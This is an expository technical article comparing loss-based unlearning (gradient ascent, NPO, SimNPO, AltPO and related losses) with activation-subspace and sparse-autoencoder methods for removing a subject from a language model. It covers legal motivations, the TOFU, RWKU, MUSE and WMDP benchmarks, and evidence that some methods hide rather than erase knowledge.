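# Removing a subject from a language model: activation subspaces compared with loss-based unlearning

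## What is unlearning, and where does a model hold what it knows about a subject?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose what it learned from part of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first worked on it for classifiers, then for large language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021. The material to be removed is sometimes a single passage, but often a whole subject, such as a person or a series of novels.

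Two families of methods try to remove a subject, such as a person, from a language model. One trains the model on a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the ones the developer wants, until the answers change. The other finds the directions in the model's internal activations that represent the subject and suppresses them. Either can produce a model that no longer names the person, but what remains inside the model may be very different.

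### Why a subject has to go

The most familiar reason for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay", for instance if they have withdrawn consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

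An organisation can delete a row from a database, but a language model has no such row. Training produces billions of numerical weights, and every document changes many of them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models usually hold no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it adds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters. The Board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting such data out, by direct extraction or by queries, is insignificant, which is a stricter test than whether the model declines to answer a simple question.

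Copyright raises the same issue more sharply. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court held that the model itself contained the lyrics and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them both in the model and in its outputs, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). This was a first-instance judgment and was not yet final when Meese wrote. The same court again found memorisation in the model in a 2026 case against the music generator Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A UK court had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against the maker of Stable Diffusion, holding that the image model's weights do not store the protected works, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*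 explains. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics from the output leaves the infringing copy in the model.

Unlearning can also target hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that removing the knowledge makes a model safer because a jailbreak then cannot extract it. Success depends on whether the model can still help with dangerous requests, not on whether a particular document left a trace.

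### The forget set and the model to match

Unlearning starts by dividing the training data in two. The *forget set* holds the examples whose influence should go. The *retain set* holds the examples on which the model should stay as it was. A model trained from the start without the forget set is the *retrained reference*, and it serves as the standard of success. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task as a search for the output distribution pᵤ that comes closest to the reference's distribution p\*:

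pᵤ = argmin D(p, p\*)

where D is any measure of distance between two distributions, and p ranges over the distributions that the method can reach.

Unlearning fails under this definition if the model forgets too much or too little. A model that was never trained on text about a person gives true and false statements about them roughly equal probability. If a model gives the true statements abnormally low probability, it has learned which statements to avoid, and that is information about the person. The definition also compares only outputs, so two models could satisfy it and still differ internally.

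The reference rarely exists, because a developer who could retrain a large model for each request would not need unlearning. Researchers get around this by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small body of text. They fine-tune one copy of a model on all of the new text and another copy on all of it except the part to forget. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls the second copy a "retain model" because it was not retrained from scratch. This copy is a good control for what the fine-tuning added, but a weaker guide to knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of web pages during its original training.

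### A subject is more than its sentences

Knowledge of a subject has no clear boundary, whereas forgetting a sentence only requires a model to stop reproducing one string. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, give the example of the novelist Stephen King. A model that has forgotten him should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. They compare finding every training document behind such knowledge to finding a needle in a haystack. Qiu and colleagues note that, in practice, developers use a list of texts about the subject to stand for it and hope that the list covers enough.

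A user can ask about the subject in many ways that the list may miss. Jin and colleagues test nine, including aliases and other synonyms, questions in French, German and Spanish, and reverse queries that describe the person and ask for the name. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) adds descriptions, relations and contextual clues.

A result from Jin and colleagues shows that what a model can recall depends on how it is asked. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about a target. On ordinary questions, its score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 76.4 to 13.4. On fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people, it fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions, but most of the target knowledge could still be retrieved. The training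 also blocked knowledge of *neighbouring* subjects that the model was supposed to keep, lowering its score on questions about them from 85.3 to 45.6.

Maini and colleagues doubt that famous people are the right test of unlearning, and they question what it would mean for a model to forget a former president. They expect erasure requests to come mostly from people who appear in a handful of documents, which seems right for legal requests. Famous people remain useful to researchers because nearly every model has learned about them, but a failure to remove Stephen King does not show that a private citizen is equally hard to remove.

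### One question through a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that pass vectors from one to the next. Suppose a user gives Llama 3 8B the prompt "The author of *The Shining* is".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. These vectors then pass through 32 layers. The vector at a given token and layer is the *hidden state*, or activation. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state after layer l is

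hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is what the attention block adds and mₗ is what the MLP block adds.

An MLP block works a little like a lookup table. It compares the hidden state with thousands of learned patterns and adds a corresponding vector for each pattern that matches. If some patterns match when the text mentions *The Shining*, their vectors can push the hidden state towards "Stephen King". Mahmood and colleagues build on earlier experiments that traced factual associations to these blocks.

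After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at the last token into word probabilities. The matrix has one row u(w) for each of about 128,000 tokens w in the vocabulary, and the model computes

p(w) = exp(u(w) · h) / Σ exp(u(w′) · h)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If all has gone well, " Stephen" comes out on top.

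A model stores its knowledge of a subject permanently in its weights, spread over many matrices, and represents it temporarily in its hidden states while processing a prompt that calls it up. It is less clear which layers hold the knowledge. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four consecutive layers at a time, tuning the early layers produced the best forgetting with little harm to neighbouring knowledge. Mahmood and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations on prompts about a subject differ most clearly from other activations in the middle and late layers. These findings are compatible, because a change in the early layers can stop the model from recognising a name, while the effects of recognising it are easiest to see in later layers. The layers where a subject's trace is most visible therefore need not be the best place to intervene.

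### Directions, subspaces and projection

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is an arrow v of length one. A simple way to get a direction for a subject is to average the hidden states over prompts about it, average them again over other prompts, and take the difference:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average for the subject and μ₀ is the average for everything else. Dividing by the length of their difference makes the arrow one unit long.

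One arrow may not capture a subject. A *subspace* is everything that a few directions can reach by stretching and adding:

S = {c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ, for any numbers c₁, …, cₖ}

The *subject subspace* is the direction or few directions along which prompts about the subject differ from other prompts. *Projection* picks out the part of a hidden state that lies in the subspace. If the directions are at right angles to each other, it is

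P(h) = (v₁ · h)v₁ + … + (vₖ · h)vₖ

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden state is h = (5, 5) and the subject's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h = 7, so the projection of h onto v is (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). This remainder is at right angles to v, so it contains no information along that direction, and the rest of the hidden state is unchanged.

This assumption makes the approach appealing, but it may be wrong. If the model represents Stephen King and American horror fiction in general partly along the same direction, subtracting one damages the other. If some of what the model knows about King lies outside the subspace, that knowledge remains after the subtraction.

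### Four benchmarks

TOFU is the most controlled of the four test beds relevant here. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from this data. In forget10, the hardest standard task, the model must forget 20 authors, or 400 questions.

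TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, is based on a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model could come from the same distribution. Before any unlearning, Maini and colleagues got a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for Llama 2 7B on the 10% forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) takes anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This reading is generous, since a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The value also depends on the number of questions in the test, which ranges from 40 to 400 across the splits listed in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). The same gap between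 two models gives a much higher p-value on the smallest split. A second score, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a very low result on any one of them sharply lowers the score.

RWKU, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, covers 200 famous people. It has 13,131 probes for knowledge that should be removed and 11,379 for neighbouring knowledge that should be kept, and it scores responses by their word overlap with the right answer. The benchmark supplies no forget set, so Jin and colleagues had the model write texts about each person and used those. Later users do not always do the same. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten of the people together, using passages that come with the benchmark.

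MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model continues a passage word for word (VerbMem), whether it answers questions about the content (KnowMem), and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data (PrivLeak). It also measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain, and how all these results change as removal requests grow larger or arrive one after another. PrivLeak compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, so zero is ideal and a large positive or negative value is bad. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the membership test behind PrivLeak can vary a lot from one random sample to another.

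WMDP, by Li and colleagues, is a set of four-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original paper describes 4,157 questions, but the version in current use has 3,668, which *TULIP* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Guessing gives 25%, so a successful method lowers accuracy to about that level. Researchers check for damage to the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, according to *ICCU* (2026).

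Only TOFU and MUSE come with a reference model. On RWKU and WMDP, a researcher can show that scores fell but cannot compare them with the scores of a model that never had the knowledge.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"Activation methods against loss-based methods" sounds like one contrast. It runs together three decisions, and a developer can make each of them separately.

- Where to define the target: on the model's outputs, or on its activations.
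- Where to make the change: in the weights, or at runtime, while the model processes a prompt.
- How to find the change: by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in many small steps to lower a loss, or by calculating it directly.

| Method | Target | Change | How found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which make the forget set's text less likely | Outputs | Weights | Gradient descent |
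| Representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes activations towards a random direction | Activations | Weights | Gradient descent |
| Solving for the weights that yield a chosen activation | Activations | Weights | Direct calculation |
| Damping a subject's mean-difference direction | Activations | Runtime | Direct calculation |
| Subtracting the word scores of a specially trained assistant model | Outputs | Runtime | Gradient descent, on the assistant |

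RMU causes confusion most often because it works on activations but also has a loss and changes the weights by gradient descent. In those last two respects, it is closer to gradient ascent than to a runtime edit. The choice between gradient descent and direct calculation also affects how long unlearning takes. *GROM* (2026) calculates its weight edit in closed form and takes 0.3 minutes on either MUSE collection, while the gradient-based methods it is compared with take between 18 and 62.5 minutes.

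Some methods combine the two approaches. Mahmood and colleagues calculate a subject's direction from activations and damp it at runtime. They then collect the damped model's answers and use gradient descent to train a small set of add-on weights to prefer those answers, so an output loss makes the change permanent.

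## How does unlearning by optimising an output loss work?

Unlearning with an output loss is fine-tuning with an unusual goal. The developer computes a loss from the probabilities that the model gives to the forget set and the retain set, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the shared objective as

L(θ) = E_F[ℓ_f(y|x; θ)] + λ · E_R[ℓ_r(y|x; θ)]

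Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt and y is its answer. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten an answer, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it has kept one. The coefficient λ sets how much the retain loss counts.

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the current model gives to the answer. Some developers instead penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the original model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* and recommended the KL version. Most research, though, has been on the forget loss.

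### Why gradient ascent runs away

The oldest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

ℓ_GA = log p(y|x)

Training on a text raised the probability the model assigns to it, so training in the opposite direction should undo the effect. This method is called *gradient ascent*, and researchers adopted it from work on classifiers.

The trouble shows in the gradient. Let z(w) stand for u(w) · h, the score, or logit, that the final matrix gives to word w. For a target word t,

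log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp(z(w))

and differentiating gives

∂ log p(t) / ∂z(t) = 1 − p(t)

∂ log p(t) / ∂z(w) = −p(w), for every other word w

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use this derivative to explain the method's failures. Each step pushes the target's score down in proportion to 1 − p(t). If the model gives " Stephen" a probability of 0.99 after "The author of *The Shining* is", the push has size 0.01. When the probability falls to 0.01, the push grows to 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the word becomes even less likely. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its push fades as the model learns a word, whereas gradient ascent pushes hardest on words the model has already forgotten. Gradient ascent also has no stopping point, because log p(t) falls without limit as p(t) approaches zero.

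Unlearning by optimising an output loss changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does, so its other abilities suffer. When Fan and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama 2 7B on the 5% split of TOFU, model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.00. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the data, was still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Stopping early helps a little. On the 1% split, *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. But the best moment to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

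### Adding a retain loss, then a brake

*GradDiff*, short for gradient difference, adds the retain loss to gradient ascent:

L_GradDiff = E_F[log p(y|x)] − λ · E_R[log p(y|x)]

Adding a retain term to the loss trains the model to keep its other knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' test, it raised utility from 0.00 to 0.56, but forget quality remained at about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The forget term still has no lower bound, and its gradient can conflict with the retain gradient. Ren and colleagues review later variants that rescale both gradients to the same length so that neither overwhelms the other.

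*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) changes the forget term itself. It derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and leaves out the preferred one. If p₀ is the probability under the original model and r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x), the loss is

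ℓ_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

The constant β is an inverse temperature, and the loss can never fall below zero. Because p₀ does not change during training, the gradient is

∇ℓ_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇log p(y|x)

The first factor is a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which slows the updates. The second is the gradient used in gradient ascent.

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, when log r reaches −20, r^β is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the weight is 0.27/1.135 ≈ 0.24. When log r reaches −50, the weight is about 0.01. The log-ratio is summed over the whole answer, so in a 40-token answer, −20 means that each token keeps, on average, about 61% of its original probability. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any given r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

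*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, in a simplified logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. In experiments on the 10% split of TOFU, NPO with a retain loss kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility, and no method outside the NPO family reached that threshold. With a heavier retain loss, NPO also exceeded 0.05 when the model had to forget 90% of the authors in the dataset.

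Fan and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison with the original model. Every answer starts with a weight of 1, however hard it is to forget, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the early steps and does much of its damage there. It also forgets unevenly. On the 5% split, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Their alternative, *SimNPO*, drops the original model and adjusts for the answer's length |y|:

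ℓ_SimNPO = (2/β) · log(1 + p(y|x)^(β/|y|))

SimNPO slows the unlearning of an answer according to how likely the answer still is per token, whereas NPO does so according to how far that likelihood has fallen. SimNPO's forget quality on the full 5% split was 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO. This difference means little, because the test distinguishes a model from the reference only when the value is below a threshold, and both values are far above it.

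On the MUSE benchmark, after unlearning the Harry Potter books, the SimNPO model scored 48.3 on knowledge it should have kept, and the NPO model scored 23.7. A reference model retrained without the books scored 74.5, so even SimNPO lost a lot of that knowledge. On questions about the books, the SimNPO model scored zero and the reference scored 28.9, so SimNPO removed too much if the goal is to match the reference.

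### Training a replacement answer

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of an answer without specifying what should take its place. "I don't know" training specifies it. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of a refusal and trained the model on those:

ℓ_IDK = −log p(y_idk|x)

The refusal-training loss is bounded below and has a definite target, so it does not diverge. But it contains no term that lowers the probability of the original answer. Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, a score for how much of the target text a model still holds, on two models and three TOFU splits. Refusal training raised the score in all six cases, including from 0.56 to 0.80 for Phi-1.5 on the 5% split.

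A likely reason is that the refusal competes with the old answer only at the first few words, and the loss doesn't change how the model predicts the words after those. This would also explain why the model that Jin and colleagues trained to decline questions about certain people could still fill in blanks about them.

Using DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer does push the original down, though Maini and colleagues found this unstable. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, blame the refusal itself. It is the same for every question and unlike anything the model would normally say there, so the weights have to change more. Their method, *AltPO*, prompts the model to invent several plausible but false answers to each question and uses those as the preferred answers:

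ℓ_AltPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (r_f / r_a)^β)

Here r_f is the ratio of current to original probability for the answer to forget, and r_a is the same ratio for an invented one. The loss is NPO's formula with r_f / r_a in place of r, averaged over the invented answers. Training can therefore lower the loss by making a sensible invented answer more likely, as well as by making the true answer less likely.

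Mekala and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. These are their results for Llama 2 on the 10% split, where every unlearning method includes a retain loss:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
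| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO does well on both standard TOFU scores, but four-fifths of its answers about the forgotten authors failed this check. The scores don't detect the problem because forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared sentences, and model utility excludes the forgotten authors. Nonsensical answers are also a privacy risk because they can show an outsider which people the developer tried to remove.

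One drawback of AltPO is that it trains the model to state falsehoods. Mekala and colleagues use several alternative answers per question so that the model does not become confident in any one of them. The falsehoods matter little for invented authors, but a real person who asked for erasure may not want a false biography instead.

Scores like these also depend heavily on the settings. On the same split with Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues found a forget quality of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for NPO, rather than 0.68. A single paper's ranking of output losses is therefore weak evidence.

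### The case for training on outputs

Despite these faults, optimising an output loss has the advantage that a developer who wants a model to stop discussing Stephen King does not need to know which layers or directions represent him. The loss measures what the model says, which is what people ask to change. Success is also usually defined by comparing output distributions, so the training goal matches the test.

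Ren and colleagues add that genuine removal has to change the weights, because training stored the knowledge there. Optimising an output loss changes them, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight in every layer according to its effect on the answer. A method that edits only a few chosen layers could miss knowledge stored elsewhere. The result is an ordinary set of weights, with no extra component that someone could switch off. Wang and colleagues, who document the failures of gradient ascent in detail, still consider losses of this type promising if developers can prevent excessive unlearning.

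However, optimising an output loss can reach every layer without changing the right things there. Gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss quickly, and hiding an answer may be quicker than erasing it.

### What the training changes inside the model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the change directly. They treat an MLP block as a lookup table, in which each coefficient c measures how strongly a learned pattern matches and scales the *value vector* stored for it:

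MLP output = c₁ · value₁ + … + cₙ · valueₙ

Unlearning could alter the value vectors, which hold the stored facts. It could instead leave those vectors unchanged and alter the coefficients, which set how strongly the model uses each one, or it could alter the attention blocks.

To separate these possibilities, Hong and colleagues used DPO and GradDiff to unlearn ten well-known concepts each from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They trained on passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from a replication of Llama's. Then they restored one component at a time to its original state, in windows of five layers, and measured how far the output returned:

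recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

The distance is the mean squared error between the models' word scores over the next 30 tokens. A recovery of 1 means the original behaviour is back.

Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001 in any window. Restoring the attention outputs in the middle or later layers recovered more than 0.3 in one model and more than 0.4 in the other. Restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers recovered 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs raised the peak above 0.9.

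These results suggest that an unlearned model processes a question as follows. Unlearning has left the value vectors effectively unchanged, but attention passes on somewhat different information in the middle and later layers. The last MLP blocks then compute different coefficients, so they add a different mixture of value vectors to the hidden state, and the score of the forgotten word drops just before the model produces its output.

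The value-vector result is stronger evidence than the coefficient result because it concerns the unlearned model's own weights. The coefficients are activations copied from the original model, which still knew the answer, and copying them in so close to the output may copy the answer too. The 0.8 therefore shows where the two models differ, but not that the unlearned model could produce the answer by itself. The windowed design could also miss many small changes to value vectors that matter only in combination.

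Hong and colleagues also found that, across four losses including NPO, the model's answers to unrelated questions drifted from the originals along with its answers about the target. One would expect this if training altered components in late layers that many subjects share.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, reached a similar conclusion without copying activations. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. Erasure should weaken the support, but in Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning facts about celebrities generally increased the opposition by more than it reduced the support. This held for gradient ascent, GradDiff, DPO and NPO, so it extends Hong and colleagues' finding to losses that their restoration experiments did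 not cover. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that hidden states barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that unlearning also affects the early layers. For each layer, they multiplied the gradient of the unlearning loss by the gradient of the model's prediction error to estimate how much each update affects performance. For gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, the effect was largest in the first third of the layers. This is compatible with hidden states diverging late, because a small change to early weights can pass through dozens of layers and produce a visible difference in the hidden states only near the end. The late divergence shows where the answer gets suppressed, but it does not show that training left the early weights unchanged.

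The direction of the change matters as well as its depth. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, sorted the directions in Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations by how much the activations vary along them. Gradient ascent and other losses moved the activations mainly along the few directions with the most variance, which are common to many different texts, and left the rest almost unchanged. So an output loss changes the representations, but nothing in it confines the change to directions specific to the subject.

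### What has replaced the early losses

By 2026, researchers were using the losses from 2023 and 2024 largely as points of comparison. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses them to produce models for testing an evaluation metric. *Replay What Matters* (2026) compares its reinforcement learning method for unlearning with four baselines, GradDiff, refusal training, DPO and NPO.

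Some replacements repair the gradient word by word. Cha and colleagues' *inverted hinge loss* is

ℓ_IHL = 1 + p(t) − max p(w), over all words w other than t

This method replaces the target with the next most likely word. Its gradient on the target's score contains a factor of p(t), the target's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as the target becomes unlikely. Wang and colleagues get a similar effect by multiplying each token's gradient in gradient ascent by p(t)^α. Their weighted version is better than NPO at removing the text but worse at imitating a model that never saw it. On the 10% split with Llama 2 7B, it lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.83 to 0.03 and kept 0.66 on the retain set, where NPO kept only 0.13. NPO came closer to the reference on forget quality, though neither method came near 0.05.

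Other work responds to the evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge. Yang and colleagues' *SSIUU* adds a penalty to GradDiff for changing the influence of neurons that oppose the answer, so training lowers the loss mainly by weakening the neurons that support the answer. On the celebrity facts, GradDiff and SSIUU both brought Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the forget set to zero, and SSIUU kept slightly more of the retain set (84.7% against 81.0%). *CLUE* (2025) identifies the neurons that serve only the forget set and those that serve both sets, then trains the first group on the forget loss alone and the second on both losses. That may be more precise, but it requires the developer to locate the knowledge in the model, and avoiding that step is one of the main attractions of loss-based unlearning.

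*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) builds on *Partial Model Collapse*, a method that removes knowledge without penalising the old answer. Models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output, and the method directs this degradation at the knowledge to be removed.

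## How is a subject's subspace found and suppressed while the model runs?

To intervene at runtime, a developer first estimates the subject's subspace in the model's activations. An extra step in the software then suppresses that subspace whenever the model processes a prompt, without changing the weights. With an output loss, the developer instead specifies what the model should output, and gradient descent determines which weights change.

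### The contrast set determines the direction

The simplest estimate is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state on prompts about the subject minus the average on contrast prompts. Computing it requires only forward passes.

The contrast prompts matter as much as the prompts about the subject. As a simplification, suppose that each property of a prompt adds its own vector to the hidden state. The average for questions about Stephen King is then

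μ₁ = question + person + novelist + King

and subtracting the contrast average cancels whatever the two sets share:

| Contrast prompts | What the subtraction leaves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | question + person + novelist + King |
| Questions about chemistry | person + novelist + King |
| Questions about politicians | novelist + King |
| The same questions about other novelists | King |

If a developer uses ordinary web text as the contrast, suppressing the resulting direction may damage the model's answers to questions about anyone. Contrasting King with other novelists avoids this, but the difference is smaller, so estimating it reliably takes more prompts.

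The contrast can also be between two responses to the same question. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a runtime method called R-MUSE (no relation to the MUSE benchmark) for models that take images as well as text and reason before they answer. For each item in the forget set, they compare the model's hidden states when it recalls the answer with those when it refuses. The prompts are about particular people, but the difference between recalling and refusing may be much the same whichever person the prompt is about.

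### Further directions from SVD

One direction may not be enough, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is the usual way to find more. The developer puts the hidden states, or the differences between pairs of them, side by side as the columns of a matrix X and factorises it:

X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, and each has a singular value σᵢ in Σ. The share of the variation along a direction is its σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the singular values are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 72%, 18%, 8% and 2%. Li and colleagues keep the fewest directions whose shares add up to at least 80%, which here would be two.

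Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation after subtracting the average column. When the columns are differences, the average column is the mean difference, so PCA would find nothing if every pair differed by exactly the same vector. R-MUSE standardises its differences across the forget set before the SVD, so its directions describe how the items vary rather than what they have in common. A developer who wants both can keep the mean difference as the first direction and apply PCA to what remains.

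Xiao and colleagues found that many different texts share high-variance directions, so such a direction is not necessarily specific to the subject. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) offers a choice between SVD and directions from linear probes, which are small models trained to tell the forget set from the retain set. The method edits weights, but a developer faces the same choice when suppressing a subspace at runtime.

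Both approaches assume that the material to forget has something in common. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers with versions retrained without the forgotten images. In the retrained model, forgotten and retained images occupied clearly different subspaces when whole classes had been removed, but the separation was much weaker when random images had been removed from every class. Unlike an arbitrary list of documents, material about a person or a series of novels resembles a class because it shares a subject.

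### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a ready-made list of directions. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. In its simplest form, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ

The encoder vector eᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what that feature contributes to the hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many features being active at once. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

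Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which around 59 are active on a typical token. To find features for hazardous biology, they counted how often each was active on text about bioweapons and on Wikipedia text. They discarded any active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on the bioweapons text, and took the top few.

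The contrast set also affects which features are selected. Almost any biology feature is rarer in general Wikipedia articles than in virology papers. One feature that Farrell and colleagues examined in detail responds to text on evolution, mutation and natural selection, which is ordinary biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless biology as the contrast instead, which favours features specific to the hazardous material.

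Khoriaty and colleagues point out that SAEs are slow and expensive to train, so in practice the method is limited to models that already have one. It also suits broad topics better than private individuals, because an SAE trained on general text is unlikely to have a feature for someone who appears in a handful of documents.

### Subtracting the subspace

Once the developer has k directions at right angles to each other, they form the columns of a matrix U. The projection of h onto the subspace is UUᵀh, and the basic edit subtracts it:

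h′ = h − UUᵀh

SAE decoder directions are generally not orthogonal, so the developer has to convert them to an orthogonal set. Otherwise the formula subtracts their overlap more than once.

Suppose hidden states have three dimensions, and their mean is (3, 1, 0) for prompts about the subject and (1, 1, 0) for contrast prompts. The difference is (2, 0, 0), which normalizes to the direction (1, 0, 0). If a prompt about the subject produces h = (4, 2, 1), subtracting its projection onto this direction gives (0, 2, 1).

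But ordinary prompts don't have a zero in that position. They have a 1 on average. If the software edits only prompts about the subject, then a zero there marks a prompt as being about the subject, and anyone who reads the hidden states can detect it. If it edits every prompt, the marker disappears, but every ordinary hidden state moves by about one unit from where later layers normally receive it. The alternative is to set the coordinate to the contrast mean:

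h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ₀)

This gives (1, 2, 1), whose first value is ordinary. It may still leave a subtler trace, because ordinary prompts vary around 1 while the edited ones all have exactly 1.

A *partial* edit subtracts only a fraction α of the projection:

h′ = h − α · UUᵀh

With α = 0.5, the example becomes (2, 2, 1). This weakens the subject's effect on later layers, because their weights were trained with the coordinate at its full value. If the software applies the scaling to every prompt, it removes no information, since a probe trained on the edited states can double the coordinate.

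A *gated* edit multiplies the subtraction by a switch g(h) that is 1 if the prompt seems to be about the subject and 0 otherwise:

h′ = h − g(h) · α · UUᵀh

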